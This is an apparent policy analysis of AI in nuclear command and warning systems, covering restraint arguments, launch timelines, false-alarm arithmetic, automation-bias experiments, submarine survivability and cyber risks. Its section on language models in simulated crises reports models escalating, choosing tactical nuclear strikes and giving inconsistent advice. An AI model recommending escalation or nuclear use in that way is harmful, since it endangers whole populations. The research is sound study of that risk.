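The restrained state would still need an answer to faster weapons, and O'Brien lists several that keep AI out of the launch decision. The United States could invest in mobile command posts and backup communications, or restore mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft so it could stay up longer. It could also give submarine captains a "letter of last resort", sealed instructions to open if the government has been destroyed. The road- and rail-mobile missiles that Lowther and McGiffin considered would serve the same purpose. They conceded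 that a force built to survive a first strike could deter one, but objected that the country would have to accept many deaths before responding and radically change a modernization plan then expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

Legislators can impose this kind of restraint without a treaty. In 2023, members of the U.S. Congress introduced a bill that would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) cite the bill in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

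The argument for restraining alone can be set out in five steps:

1. A mistaken nuclear launch would do so much harm that a state should not add a new technology to the path towards launch without strong evidence that it is safe.
2. Nobody can yet produce that evidence for AI, because no test reproduces the whole command system in a real crisis.
3. Errors in the AI would mislead the state that uses it, whatever its rival has installed.
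4. The state can protect its ability to retaliate by other means, such as mobile missiles and backup command posts.
5. It should therefore hold back even if the rival goes ahead, and both will be safer from a war that starts by mistake.

Shanahan does not take the last step. He writes that the goal is not to halt AI adoption, and he sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design and weapon safety. He would accept outright prohibitions where careful study showed that the combined effects were too dangerous. He judges that the risks probably outweigh the benefits for uses that greatly speed up nuclear decisions or reduce the human role in launch. That judgment does not cover a model that merges radar data for an officer to check. He does not discuss what a state should do if its rival ignores the danger.

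The argument's weakest assumption is that a state loses little by going without AI. Conventional software and tired officers also make mistakes. If a machine-learning model would have caught a false alarm that the staff missed, banning the model makes a mistaken launch more likely, and the precautionary principle then counts against the ban. The alternatives also have limits, since mobile missiles protect a state only while its rival cannot find them.

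State A's restraint benefits State B only by making a mistaken launch less likely. State B may still see a slower State A as easier to threaten. If so, A's restraint would lower the risk of accidental war but raise the risk that B's threats lead to war.

### Restrain only with the rival

Some specialists doubt that one-sided limits would last. A state that sees its rival moving ahead may drop its limits for fear of being left behind, and Su and colleagues expect this pressure to drive deeper automation of nuclear forces. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* identifies a related danger.

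Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) wrote a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, sponsored by the U.S. State Department. Scientists and engineers told them that governments racing to adopt AI would probably cut short the testing that makes it reliable. If both sides agreed to limits, neither would have to rush.

The reciprocal proposals differ in what they would limit. The most basic is a shared definition of human control. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University give an American and a Chinese view of steps the two countries could take. With a shared definition, State A would know how much of the work before a launch order State B had promised to leave to people.

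Agreement may be slow. In the unofficial dialogue behind this proposal, which began in 2019, the American and Chinese teams saw a need for two parallel lists of terms, one from each side, so that each could tell what the other meant. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American list. According to Su and colleagues, some officials from countries without nuclear weapons fear that a rule about human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate, and their doubts led the United States to drop the rule from its 2023 declaration on military AI.

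Sisson and Jiang also propose that only humans have the authority to launch cyberattacks on command systems. Unlike a limit on AI in a state's own NC3, this restricts what the state does to its rival. If an AI agent broke into State A's command network without orders from anyone in State B, A could still conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin. Each state would gain a great deal from the other's promise not to allow this.

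For the near term, Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They believe no such system is in operation yet, so most states would give up little, although Russia might have to abandon or redesign Poseidon. The ban might also have to cover any platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise evade it by calling a system conventional.

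They think broad bans on AI capabilities are unlikely because states want the advantages, and they would regulate behaviour as well as capabilities. They would model the rules on two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. Similar rules could govern how underwater drones behave near another country's missile submarines. They also propose hotlines for incidents involving AI, and declarations by each state on how it uses AI in its nuclear forces.

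Wehsener and colleagues include many of the same steps in their list of confidence-building measures, which lower the chance of misreading without limiting weapons. They sort these measures into four groups: limits on AI in certain weapons and command systems, common standards for safety and responsible use, better crisis communication, and education and knowledge sharing. Each group runs from easy measures to hard ones. The first ranges from a public statement by one official to an agreement signed by several nuclear-armed states. Their example of such a statement is Shanahan's assurance that the United States would not build a dead hand with AI. They see considerable obstacles to full arms control, partly because governments are reluctant to limit a technology before they know its value to them.

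Perry World House is more hopeful. In 2026 it launched a project to find measures that Beijing and a range of American leaders might accept, because it thinks agreements may be easier to reach on AI in the nuclear domain than on other nuclear or AI questions. The centre responds to the frequent criticism that AI changes too fast for diplomacy by arguing that the relevant speed is how quickly militaries can absorb it, which takes years. It adds that much of the technology has commercial origins, so some of the standards and testing practices are already public and negotiators can refer to them without exposing secret programmes.

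In its strict form, the case for reciprocal restraint goes like this:

1. Both states would be safer if neither gave AI certain roles in nuclear decisions or in attacks on the other's command system.
2. Each fears falling behind if it holds back alone, and that fear wears down one-sided limits.
3. Matching promises ease the fear, because each state gets something for what it gives up.
4. Narrow promises are within reach, since several governments have made similar ones separately and militaries adopt AI slowly.
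5. The restrained state should therefore use its limits to obtain the rival's, and not give them away for nothing.

These specialists favour agreements because agreements can achieve more, but few would insist that a state drop a limit whenever its rival refuses to match it. Su and colleagues accept self-restraint as well as mutual restraint. The easiest measure on the list from Wehsener and colleagues, a statement by a single official, needs no partner.

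The strict form is difficult to defend because it uses existing limits as a bargaining chip. If State A's limits protect it from its own mistakes, dropping them would harm A, so State B has little reason to believe that A would do so. If the limits do not protect A, it has accepted a disadvantage for nothing, as those who favour matching would say. A could avoid this problem by keeping AI out of its own decision support for its own safety and bargaining over other things. For example, it could promise not to let AI attack B's command system in exchange for the same promise from B.

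Even that trade requires some confidence that B will keep its word, and Dodge and Hochberg would predict that B would sign and then cheat. The proposals for hotlines and codes of conduct are less open to this objection, because a state can see whether its rival answers the hotline or keeps its drones at a distance, while a promise about software inside a command centre is much harder to check.

### The questions of fact

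Evidence on whether AI improves the nuclear decisions of the state that adopts it could settle a good part of this dispute. If AI reduces false alarms and gives leaders more usable time, a state that limits it gives up real benefits, but if AI adds errors, a state that matches its rival introduces those errors into its own decisions.

The case for one-sided restraint inside the command system assumes that enough of the restrained state's weapons would survive an attack to retaliate, so it is weaker if an AI-equipped rival can destroy them. The dead hand proposal also raises the question of whether an automated launch system gives its owner bargaining power in a crisis or only adds danger. The answer depends partly on what each state believes about the other, and one-sided restraint may change those beliefs by making a state look either responsible or weak.

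How the two states rank the possible outcomes determines whether restraint is stable for one of them alone, for both together or for neither. A bargain also depends on whether each state can verify the other's restraint. States have held back from weapons and practices before, sometimes without a promise from their rivals, and the record of what followed is the closest thing to a test of all three views.

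## Does AI improve the nuclear decisions of the state that adopts it?

There appear to be no public test results for machine learning in any country's nuclear warning or decision support, so the evidence on whether it improves decisions is indirect. It comes from the timing of a missile attack, calculations about false alarms, experiments on people who work with automated aids, and crises simulated with language models.

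### Where the minutes go

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) gives a minute-by-minute account of how the United States would respond to a Russian missile launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, became a critic of quick-launch postures. Blair does not mention AI in his timeline, so the AI entries in this table are inferences from what each step involves.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | What AI could save |
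|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A satellite detects the missile's hot plume and transmits the data | Almost nothing |
| 1–4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack | Up to three minutes |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the President and connect advisers | Little, because people still have to reach a phone |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the President on the threat and the options | Seconds, though it might improve the options |
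| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and confirm the attack | Seconds, because the missiles must first come into the radars' view |
| 10–17 | The President hears updates and decides | Nothing; any time saved elsewhere would go here |
| 17–22 | The President gives the order, the Pentagon transmits it, and crews authenticate it and prepare to fire | A minute or two at most, which ordinary software might also save |
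| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos in a programmed sequence | Nothing |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land | Nothing |

AI could save the most time in the first assessment. A model that classified the satellite data instantly could give the President about ten minutes to decide, instead of the seven Blair estimates. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that the President would have only two or three minutes to weigh options, so the same saving would roughly double that time. The two estimates may differ because Blair's seven minutes include briefings. The President would have only satellite data during the extra minutes, because they would come before the radars could confirm an attack.

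AI would do less for the conference, a call that connects the President with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to get on the line in time, both in exercises and in real events. Reliable phones and better-rehearsed officials would help more with that than a machine-learning model would.

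The steps after the decision have changed little in decades. A 1975 RAND study, which the National Security Archive (2019) published in part, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president decided to launch. In Blair's timeline, the first missile leaves its silo about five minutes after the decision.

The deadline matters much less for American submarines, which in Blair's timeline start to fire 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads are already landing. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) found that even with silo-based missiles, the pressure to fire early would be high only during a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed. They considered such an attack extremely unlikely.

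AI might add more warning time against weapons that the present system misses. Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines near the American coast to escape detection for their whole flight. A model could give some warning if it found a faint trace of such a missile in data that the United States already collects, but if the missile leaves no trace there, only new sensors would help.

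### How often an alarm is real

Extra minutes help little if the alarm is false. Real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Suppose that the chance of an attack on a quiet day is 1 in 100,000. The warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in every 10,000 days without one. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real system. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

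(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.09

Ten million such days would contain 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only 99 of some 1,100 alarms, or 9 percent, would be real.

Even if AI cut false alarms tenfold, the same ten million days would contain about 100 false alarms and 99 real ones, so about half the alarms would be real.

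But if leaders in a crisis put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100, even the original system's alarm is real about 99 percent of the time. The system is only as accurate as before, so nearly all the added confidence comes from the leaders' belief that an attack was more likely.

| Chance of attack that day | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
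| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 50% |

The last row covers the case where a crisis also makes false alarms more common, as forces move, exercise and jam one another's sensors. Leaders may also misjudge the chance of attack. If they believed it was 1 in 100 when it was really 1 in 10,000, an alarm they took as 99 percent certain would be real only half the time. Better sensors would not correct that mistake, because it concerns the rival's intentions.

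A more accurate warning system can lead officers to trust its alarms more, which can cancel the gain in accuracy. Suppose an officer knows that the old system is unreliable and passes on only 5 percent of its false alarms. A new system produces a tenth as many false alarms, but after years of working with it, the officer passes on 60 percent of them. The leader would then receive about six false reports every million quiet days, compared with five before. Checking is even harder to justify in a crisis, because an officer who already expects an attack would expect 99 out of 100 alarms to be real.

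Adding a second, independent sensor helps much more than cutting false alarms tenfold. If a radar with the same error rates confirms the satellite's alarm on a quiet day, the chance of a real attack rises from 9 percent to 99.9 percent. If the radar detects nothing when it should be able to see the missiles, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. These figures hold only if the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons. A single model interpreting both feeds could misread them in the same way, which is a small version of the cascading error that Shanahan fears.

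### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. He later said he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have caught the mistake themselves.

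The episode is often used to argue against automation, but it also supports a case for better software. A model trained on many examples of sunlit cloud might never have raised the alarm. But it would have lacked Petrov's idea of how a nuclear war would begin unless its designers had included it. Adding political information could also have made matters worse. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and a model designed to treat tension as evidence of an attack could have produced a higher estimate of the risk.

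Training such a model is difficult because nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack on a nuclear-armed state. Designers can teach a model to recognise a rocket from the many test launches, space launches and conventional missile attacks that satellites have observed, but to teach it to recognise a large nuclear strike they have to rely on simulations.

Chambers and colleagues describe American false alarms that show how this could matter. In 1979, human error put a test scenario simulating a Soviet attack into the live warning system. A model trained on simulated attacks would probably have classified it as a real attack. In 1980, a faulty computer chip caused the system to display a nonexistent attack. Software that compared the display with the original sensor data could have caught that error without machine learning.

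A state would also find it hard to prove that a new model had reduced false alarms. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 days, it would need about 300,000 days without a false alarm, or more than 800 years. Engineers can test the model faster by running it on archived data, but the archive may not include the conditions that would cause the next false alarm, such as an unusual alignment of sun, cloud and satellite.

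### What people do with a fallible aid

A government might accept an imperfect model because it assumes officers will catch its mistakes. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested a similar assumption on 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions, and half had only their instruments. The researchers told the aided group that the aid could fail but the other instruments were always right.

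*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the detailed results. Each student faced 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone, over eight trials. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid followed its wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six, although their instruments contradicted it. Nearly a quarter followed the wrong advice every time, and only one student never did.

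On average, these students estimated that the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. They followed it even though they underrated it, so telling warning officers that a model makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough to prevent overreliance.

Students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, averaging 88.67 out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. According to the published paper's abstract, the unaided students out-performed the aided ones, but that was true only of the twelve events on which the aid failed. Which group did better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. On Skitka's averages, the aided group would have done worse if errors on those twelve events had counted twice as much as other errors. In nuclear warning, believing one false alarm could do far more harm than many routine mistakes.

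Professionals made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that the researchers also tested pilots on simulated flights. They reminded the pilots that there were five indicators of an engine fire besides the automated warning, and then the system displayed a false fire warning. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although they answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

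Officers in a missile warning centre should be better placed than pilots in a cockpit to notice when an aid is wrong, because they work in teams, have more than one kind of sensor, and know that false alarms have happened before. The experiments show that people tend to follow a faulty aid, but not how often trained warning officers would. How often they do so may also change with experience, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz's model of trust in AI suggests.

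### Language models in simulated crises

Choosing a response to an attack is much harder than reading a gauge. Researchers have studied how AI might advise on that choice by putting language models in charge of imaginary states.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation of this kind. In each run, one language model controlled all eight invented nations, which interacted for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomacy to a nuclear strike. All five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly. Nuclear strikes were rare. When the simulation began without a conflict, they made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2's, but a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose them about 7 percent of the time. The paper presents the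 work as a proof of concept, and much newer models have since replaced all five.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders declared an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match it. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and eight of them were concessions. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose a concession, even when it was losing.

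Time pressure seemed to have a strong effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. That is worrying for a tool meant to help in the last minutes before an attack. Payne cautions, however, that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

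The game's rules partly explain the nuclear use. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won, so a model trying to win had good reason to escalate. The game also included accidents, which replaced a leader's choice with a more extreme one. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from such accidents, and Gemini deliberately chose the third.

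Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead used separate multiple-choice questions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They count Pakistan as a seventh nuclear-armed state that has promised human control over nuclear use. Like Shanahan, they are concerned with what language models might contribute to such decisions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which state the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the stakes. They gave each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 responses.

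On the escalation questions, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of responses, depending on the model. Each recommended use in less than 2 percent of responses, and Claude never did. The combined rate for threats and use averaged 31 percent when the models advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

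Inconsistent advice is a more direct problem for decision support. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked once would not know that a second request might produce different advice. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

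Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. Some of the difference comes from the length of Payne's games. They averaged almost 16 turns, with two leaders choosing each turn, so even a 2 percent chance of nuclear use at each choice would lead to it in nearly half the games. Most of the rest probably comes from the rules, the scenarios and the wider range of nuclear options. Neither percentage is a forecast of what the model would do in a real crisis.

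Simulations like these can show that a model's advice changes with a deadline, a country's name or when the same test is repeated. A government could use them to reject a model before officers saw it. They cannot show how a fielded system would perform, because its designers would give it different instructions, data and tools, and might train it for the task. They also leave out the officers and advisers who would question or accept its recommendations. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results do not show whether the models are more or less dangerous than people.

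### What better warning could buy

Chambers and colleagues give a reason to think that limiting AI could do harm. They note that officers identified every past false warning before it led to a presidential decision on nuclear use. They think the United States is extremely unlikely to launch a massive strike when there is no threat, and worry more about confusion during an actual war. A president might misread what an enemy hoped to achieve with a limited nuclear strike, or be too unsure to act when acting would have prevented another strike. Better information would reduce both dangers.

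Their recommendations include better detection of preparations for an attack before any missile is launched, and of the damage after an attack. They do not base this on AI, but AI might be good at searching large amounts of intelligence for signs of such preparations. O'Brien's example of the unconnected photographs of a Soviet cargo ship involves this kind of search. It could provide hours or days of warning, far more than the three minutes available for the first assessment of a launch, so analysts would have time to check the result. But a false sign could lead one state to put its forces on alert, and its rival could see the alert and respond.

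A state can get some of the same benefit without AI. Of the three improvements that Chambers and colleagues consider most important, one is to prepare the president's advisers better, and another is to make nuclear forces and command systems able to survive an attack.

AI could also check alarms instead of raising them. Officers would assess the sensor data as they do now, and a model would look only for signs of a false alarm, such as glare or a faulty chip. If it caught nine in ten false alarms, it would provide the tenfold reduction in the Bayes example without adding to the case for launch. A state that bars all machine learning from its warning system could not use this check. The main danger is that the model would classify a real attack as a false alarm, which would do the most harm to a state that depended on silos.

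## Can an AI-equipped rival destroy the restrained state's ability to retaliate?

One-sided restraint becomes dangerous if the rival can use AI to destroy the restrained state's weapons or keep orders from reaching them. Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* lists both among the ways military AI could undermine deterrence.

The rival could try to find the restrained state's missile submarines, track its mobile missiles on land, or disrupt its command system. None of these looks likely to disarm a large nuclear power in the near future, but a state with few weapons is much more vulnerable.

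### Finding submarines

Navies hunt submarines mostly with passive sonar, which picks up the sound a submarine makes and shows the submarine's direction but not its distance reliably. The quietest boats make so little sound that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Active sonar sends out pulses and detects their echoes, but a submarine can usually detect the pulses from much farther away than the hunter can detect the submarine.

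AI can help pick a submarine's sound out of the background noise. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examines several new technologies, including quantum sensors and satellites, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection. Sanchez calls the improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

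Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, gives reasons why AI improves submarine detection only slightly. With enough training data, neural networks can classify sonar signals better than older software, but published systems still do worse as the submarine's sound fades into the noise. A search also requires deciding thousands or even millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine, so a model sensitive enough to catch the faintest signals would swamp its users with false alarms. According to *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), ocean warming is also helping submarines hide by shortening the range of underwater acoustic detection in most areas.

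Stefanick uses an example to show how slow a search would be. Five missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres of sea, about the area he assumes for Russia's protected waters and also for China's. Each keeps to its own region of 600,000 square kilometres. The United States knows the regions and sends two attack submarines to each. The attack submarines detect anything within 10 kilometres, never raise a false alarm, and travel at 10 kilometres an hour.

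Each hunter sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour, so a pair covers its region in about 63 days. That would be enough if the missile submarine stayed still. If it moves, it may slip into water that the hunters have already searched, and the chance of finding it is then roughly:

1 − e^(−t/63), where t is the number of days

The hunters have about a 60 percent chance of finding a given submarine within 60 days and about a 10 percent chance of finding all five. Within 180 days, the chances rise to about 95 percent and 77 percent.

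If AI doubled the detection range, it would halve these times, so the hunters would still need 90 days to reach the same 77 percent. Even then, they might not be able to destroy all five submarines at once. For a surprise attack, they would have to follow a submarine found on day 10 until they found the last one, because sinking it immediately would warn the others. American missile submarines have patrol areas about ten times as large, so the same search would take about five years at the original detection range.

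An attack submarine can avoid searching for a missile submarine by waiting outside its port and following it out. American submarines did this to Soviet ones during the Cold War, when the American ones were much quieter. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China. A missile submarine can also try to expose a pursuer by leading it past seabed sensors near home. Using ten attack submarines to trail Russia's missile submarines and ten to trail China's would take 20 of the 50 that the United States had in 2022, and a war would create many other uses for them.

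Underwater drones would be cheaper than submarines, but their power is limited. Stefanick cites a Chinese estimate that a large drone with an improved energy system could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9 kilometres an hour, which would take less than two weeks. Drones would therefore have to take turns following a submarine. If they could signal each other over 10 kilometres, following a submarine anywhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 of them, plus many more in transit or under repair. The signals could also reveal the drones' positions.

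Narrow passages make submarines easier to track, but tracking them may still be too difficult. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that British and Chinese missile submarines have to pass through known chokepoints. He argues that monitoring even these would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve, as well as AI.

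Other specialists expect the oceans to become transparent. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues argue in *Transparent Oceans?* that hiding missile submarines from future sensors may prove impossible. A forecast published by City St George's, a London university, puts the change as early as the 2030s. The specialists disagree less about AI than about whether navies can deploy, power and connect enough sensors across the oceans, since AI can analyse only the sounds that sensors record.

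AI also helps the side hiding its submarines. A navy can collect sound continuously from fixed sensors in its home waters, which gives it better training data there than a foreign navy could get. It could also use generative AI to make decoys sound more like submarines. State A can do both within its own limits, because a ban on AI in warning and decision support need not cover sonar.

These findings are most reassuring for the largest navies. Stefanick analysed the American, Russian and Chinese fleets, and Sanchez drew his conclusion about forces that are survivable today. A state with one or two noisy submarines cannot assume the findings apply to it.

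### How many submarines are enough

A state does not need all its submarines to survive. Suppose that an attacker destroys each of N submarines at sea with probability x, and that the fate of one boat has no bearing on the others. The attacker destroys all of them with probability x^N, so the chance that at least one survives is:

1 − x^N

With x = 0.5, one submarine has a 50 percent chance of surviving, but the chance that at least one of six survives is 98.4 percent. The formula assumes that losses are independent, and they may not be. Stolen patrol plans or a noisy part in every boat could expose the whole fleet, and a breakdown in communications could leave every crew without orders. AI could make losses less independent, because a model trained to recognise one submarine would probably recognise others of the same design.

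If there is a 20 percent chance of a failure common to all the boats, the chance that at least one survives and can fire falls to 0.8 × (1 − x^N), or about 79 percent for six boats.

| Submarines at sea | At least one survives if x = 0.5 | Same, with a 20% chance of common failure | At least one survives if x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 19% |
| 4 | 94% | 75% | 34% |
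| 6 | 98% | 79% | 47% |
| 12 | More than 99.9% | 80% | 72% |

Only submarines at sea count, because satellites can see those in port. A small navy with three or four boats may have just one on patrol, and a second would raise the chance that at least one survives from 40 to 60 percent in the third column. A navy with six at sea would gain almost nothing from six more, because the chance can't exceed 80 percent however many boats it has. Adding a different kind of weapon would help more. If the state also had mobile missiles on land, with an independent 50 percent chance that at least one would survive, its overall chance would rise from 79 to 89 percent. That gain would disappear if the common failure were in a command system that served both.

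Asia Times reports claims in Chinese articles that an AI-based system cuts enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, object that this would require many layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on the target's signature. Even if the claim were true, the same formula gives about a 26 percent chance that at least one of six submarines would survive, assuming each one's survival is independent of the others'.

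At 79 percent, an attacker would suffer retaliation about four times in five. Even a 40 percent chance of retaliation might deter most leaders, given the damage that one submarine could do. But the state that owns the submarine may find 40 percent alarming, and its confidence that it can retaliate affects how it uses AI.

### Tracking missiles on land

A truck-mounted missile launcher is easier to see than a submarine, but it can drive away before a weapon arrives. Horowitz accepts that drones could spend long periods watching for launchers, and that AI could combine the drones' data with other intelligence quickly enough to track launchers in near-real time. The attacker would still have to send the location to a missile or aircraft, which would then need time to reach the target.

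AI could remove only part of the delay between spotting a mobile launcher and striking it. Suppose a launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile lands 40 minutes after a drone spots it. Ten of those minutes go to analysing the images and passing on the location, and 30 to the missile's flight. When the missile lands, the launcher could be up to 27 kilometres away, somewhere in a circle of about 2,200 square kilometres. If AI reduced the ten minutes to zero, the circle would still cover about 1,260 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow the area, but one warhead could not cover it.

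An attacker could do better by updating the missile's course in flight or by keeping armed drones close to the launchers. The first method requires the attacker to track the launcher without interruption and maintain a working link to the missile. The second requires drones to survive over the defender's territory, probably for days, without causing the defender to disperse its forces or fire.

The attacker would also have to hit nearly all the launchers at about the same time, because the crews of any that escaped could hide or fire. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers would have about a 0.5 percent chance of destroying them all, and on average five would survive. Against ten launchers, the chance of destroying them all would be about 35 percent. A small arsenal is therefore much easier to eliminate, and a small country also has fewer places to hide launchers.

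Horowitz concludes that so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate, especially if the other side were already hiding its launchers. He makes an exception for an attack without warning. He also warns that the danger would grow if AI, batteries, communications and strike weapons all improved faster than most experts expect.

### Disrupting the command system

An attack on the command system would leave the submarines and launchers intact but might keep the order to fire from reaching them. Extra submarines cannot offset this failure because they depend on the same command system. AI could plausibly help an attacker find weaknesses in software or produce convincing false information.

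The attacker would have trouble knowing whether the attack had worked. It could not rehearse on the other side's real system, and it might not know about every backup. Even if the other side's transmitters went silent, its submarines might still have some contact or standing instructions.

According to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026), the damage an attack could do depends on the network's layout. A network that sends everything through a small number of large hubs can fail after losing only a few, while one with many small hubs and several paths between them can lose many and keep working. States may still prefer the centralised kind because it is more efficient and gives leaders tighter control over nuclear weapons.

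An attack that only partly worked would also be dangerous. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* says that interference with a command system can confuse decision-makers and give states reasons to misrepresent the balance of power in a crisis. For instance, an attacker would hide its access to a rival's network so that the rival could not cut it off. The rival would then enter the crisis overconfident in its weapons.

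A complete ban on AI could leave the restrained state, State A, more exposed to cyberattack. The Pentagon already uses AI to help protect its nuclear command system from such attacks. If A barred this use, it might be slower to find intrusions by a rival that used AI to attack. A can avoid the problem by allowing AI in network defence while keeping it out of warning and decision support. It can also reduce its exposure without AI by adding backup links or, as Sethi recommends, by physically separating launch commands from early-warning systems.

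### War games with a cyber advantage

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) provides the best experimental evidence on how leaders might use such an advantage. It reports a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. About 71 percent of the players were American, and more than half were professionals with at least 15 years' experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with an equally strong neighbour.

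The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyberweapon that was highly likely to cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. They told other teams that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. In a third group of teams both sides had the weapon, and in a fourth neither did. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

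| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberweapon only | 41% | 21% |
| A cyberweapon and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Among teams with only the cyberweapon, 45 percent used it in the first scenario and 82 percent in the second. Many teams also planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces by other means, such as air strikes and special operations.

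Schneider and colleagues expected that fear might drive a vulnerable state to strike first, as much of the earlier literature predicted, but they found little sign of this. Players who knew their command system had a weakness often became more cautious, and some said they doubted their weapons would work. However, many vulnerable teams delegated launch authority to lower commanders or automated it. The researchers attribute the most aggressive behaviour to overconfidence among teams that held the cyberweapon.

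The percentages for nuclear use come from few cases. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 percent represents about six teams. The teams also had no live opponent to respond to their moves. The researchers made the cyberweapon stronger than a real one would probably be, to test the worst case. A real cabinet would have more reason to doubt that such a weapon would work.

The game did not involve AI, but its results matter when one state limits AI and its rival does not. If State B believes that its AI can disable A's command system or find A's submarines, B may take risks that it would otherwise avoid, even if that belief is wrong. B could then start a war because it expects A's submarines to be unable to retaliate, when in fact they could survive and do so.

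### Who can afford restraint

Horowitz argues from the importance of second-strike capability that the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. A confident state gains little from faster or more automatic systems and would still run the risk that they fail. A state that fears losing its weapons at the start of a war may accept that risk. If Horowitz is right, a state can limit AI safely when its forces are secure, but may not be able to when they are vulnerable.

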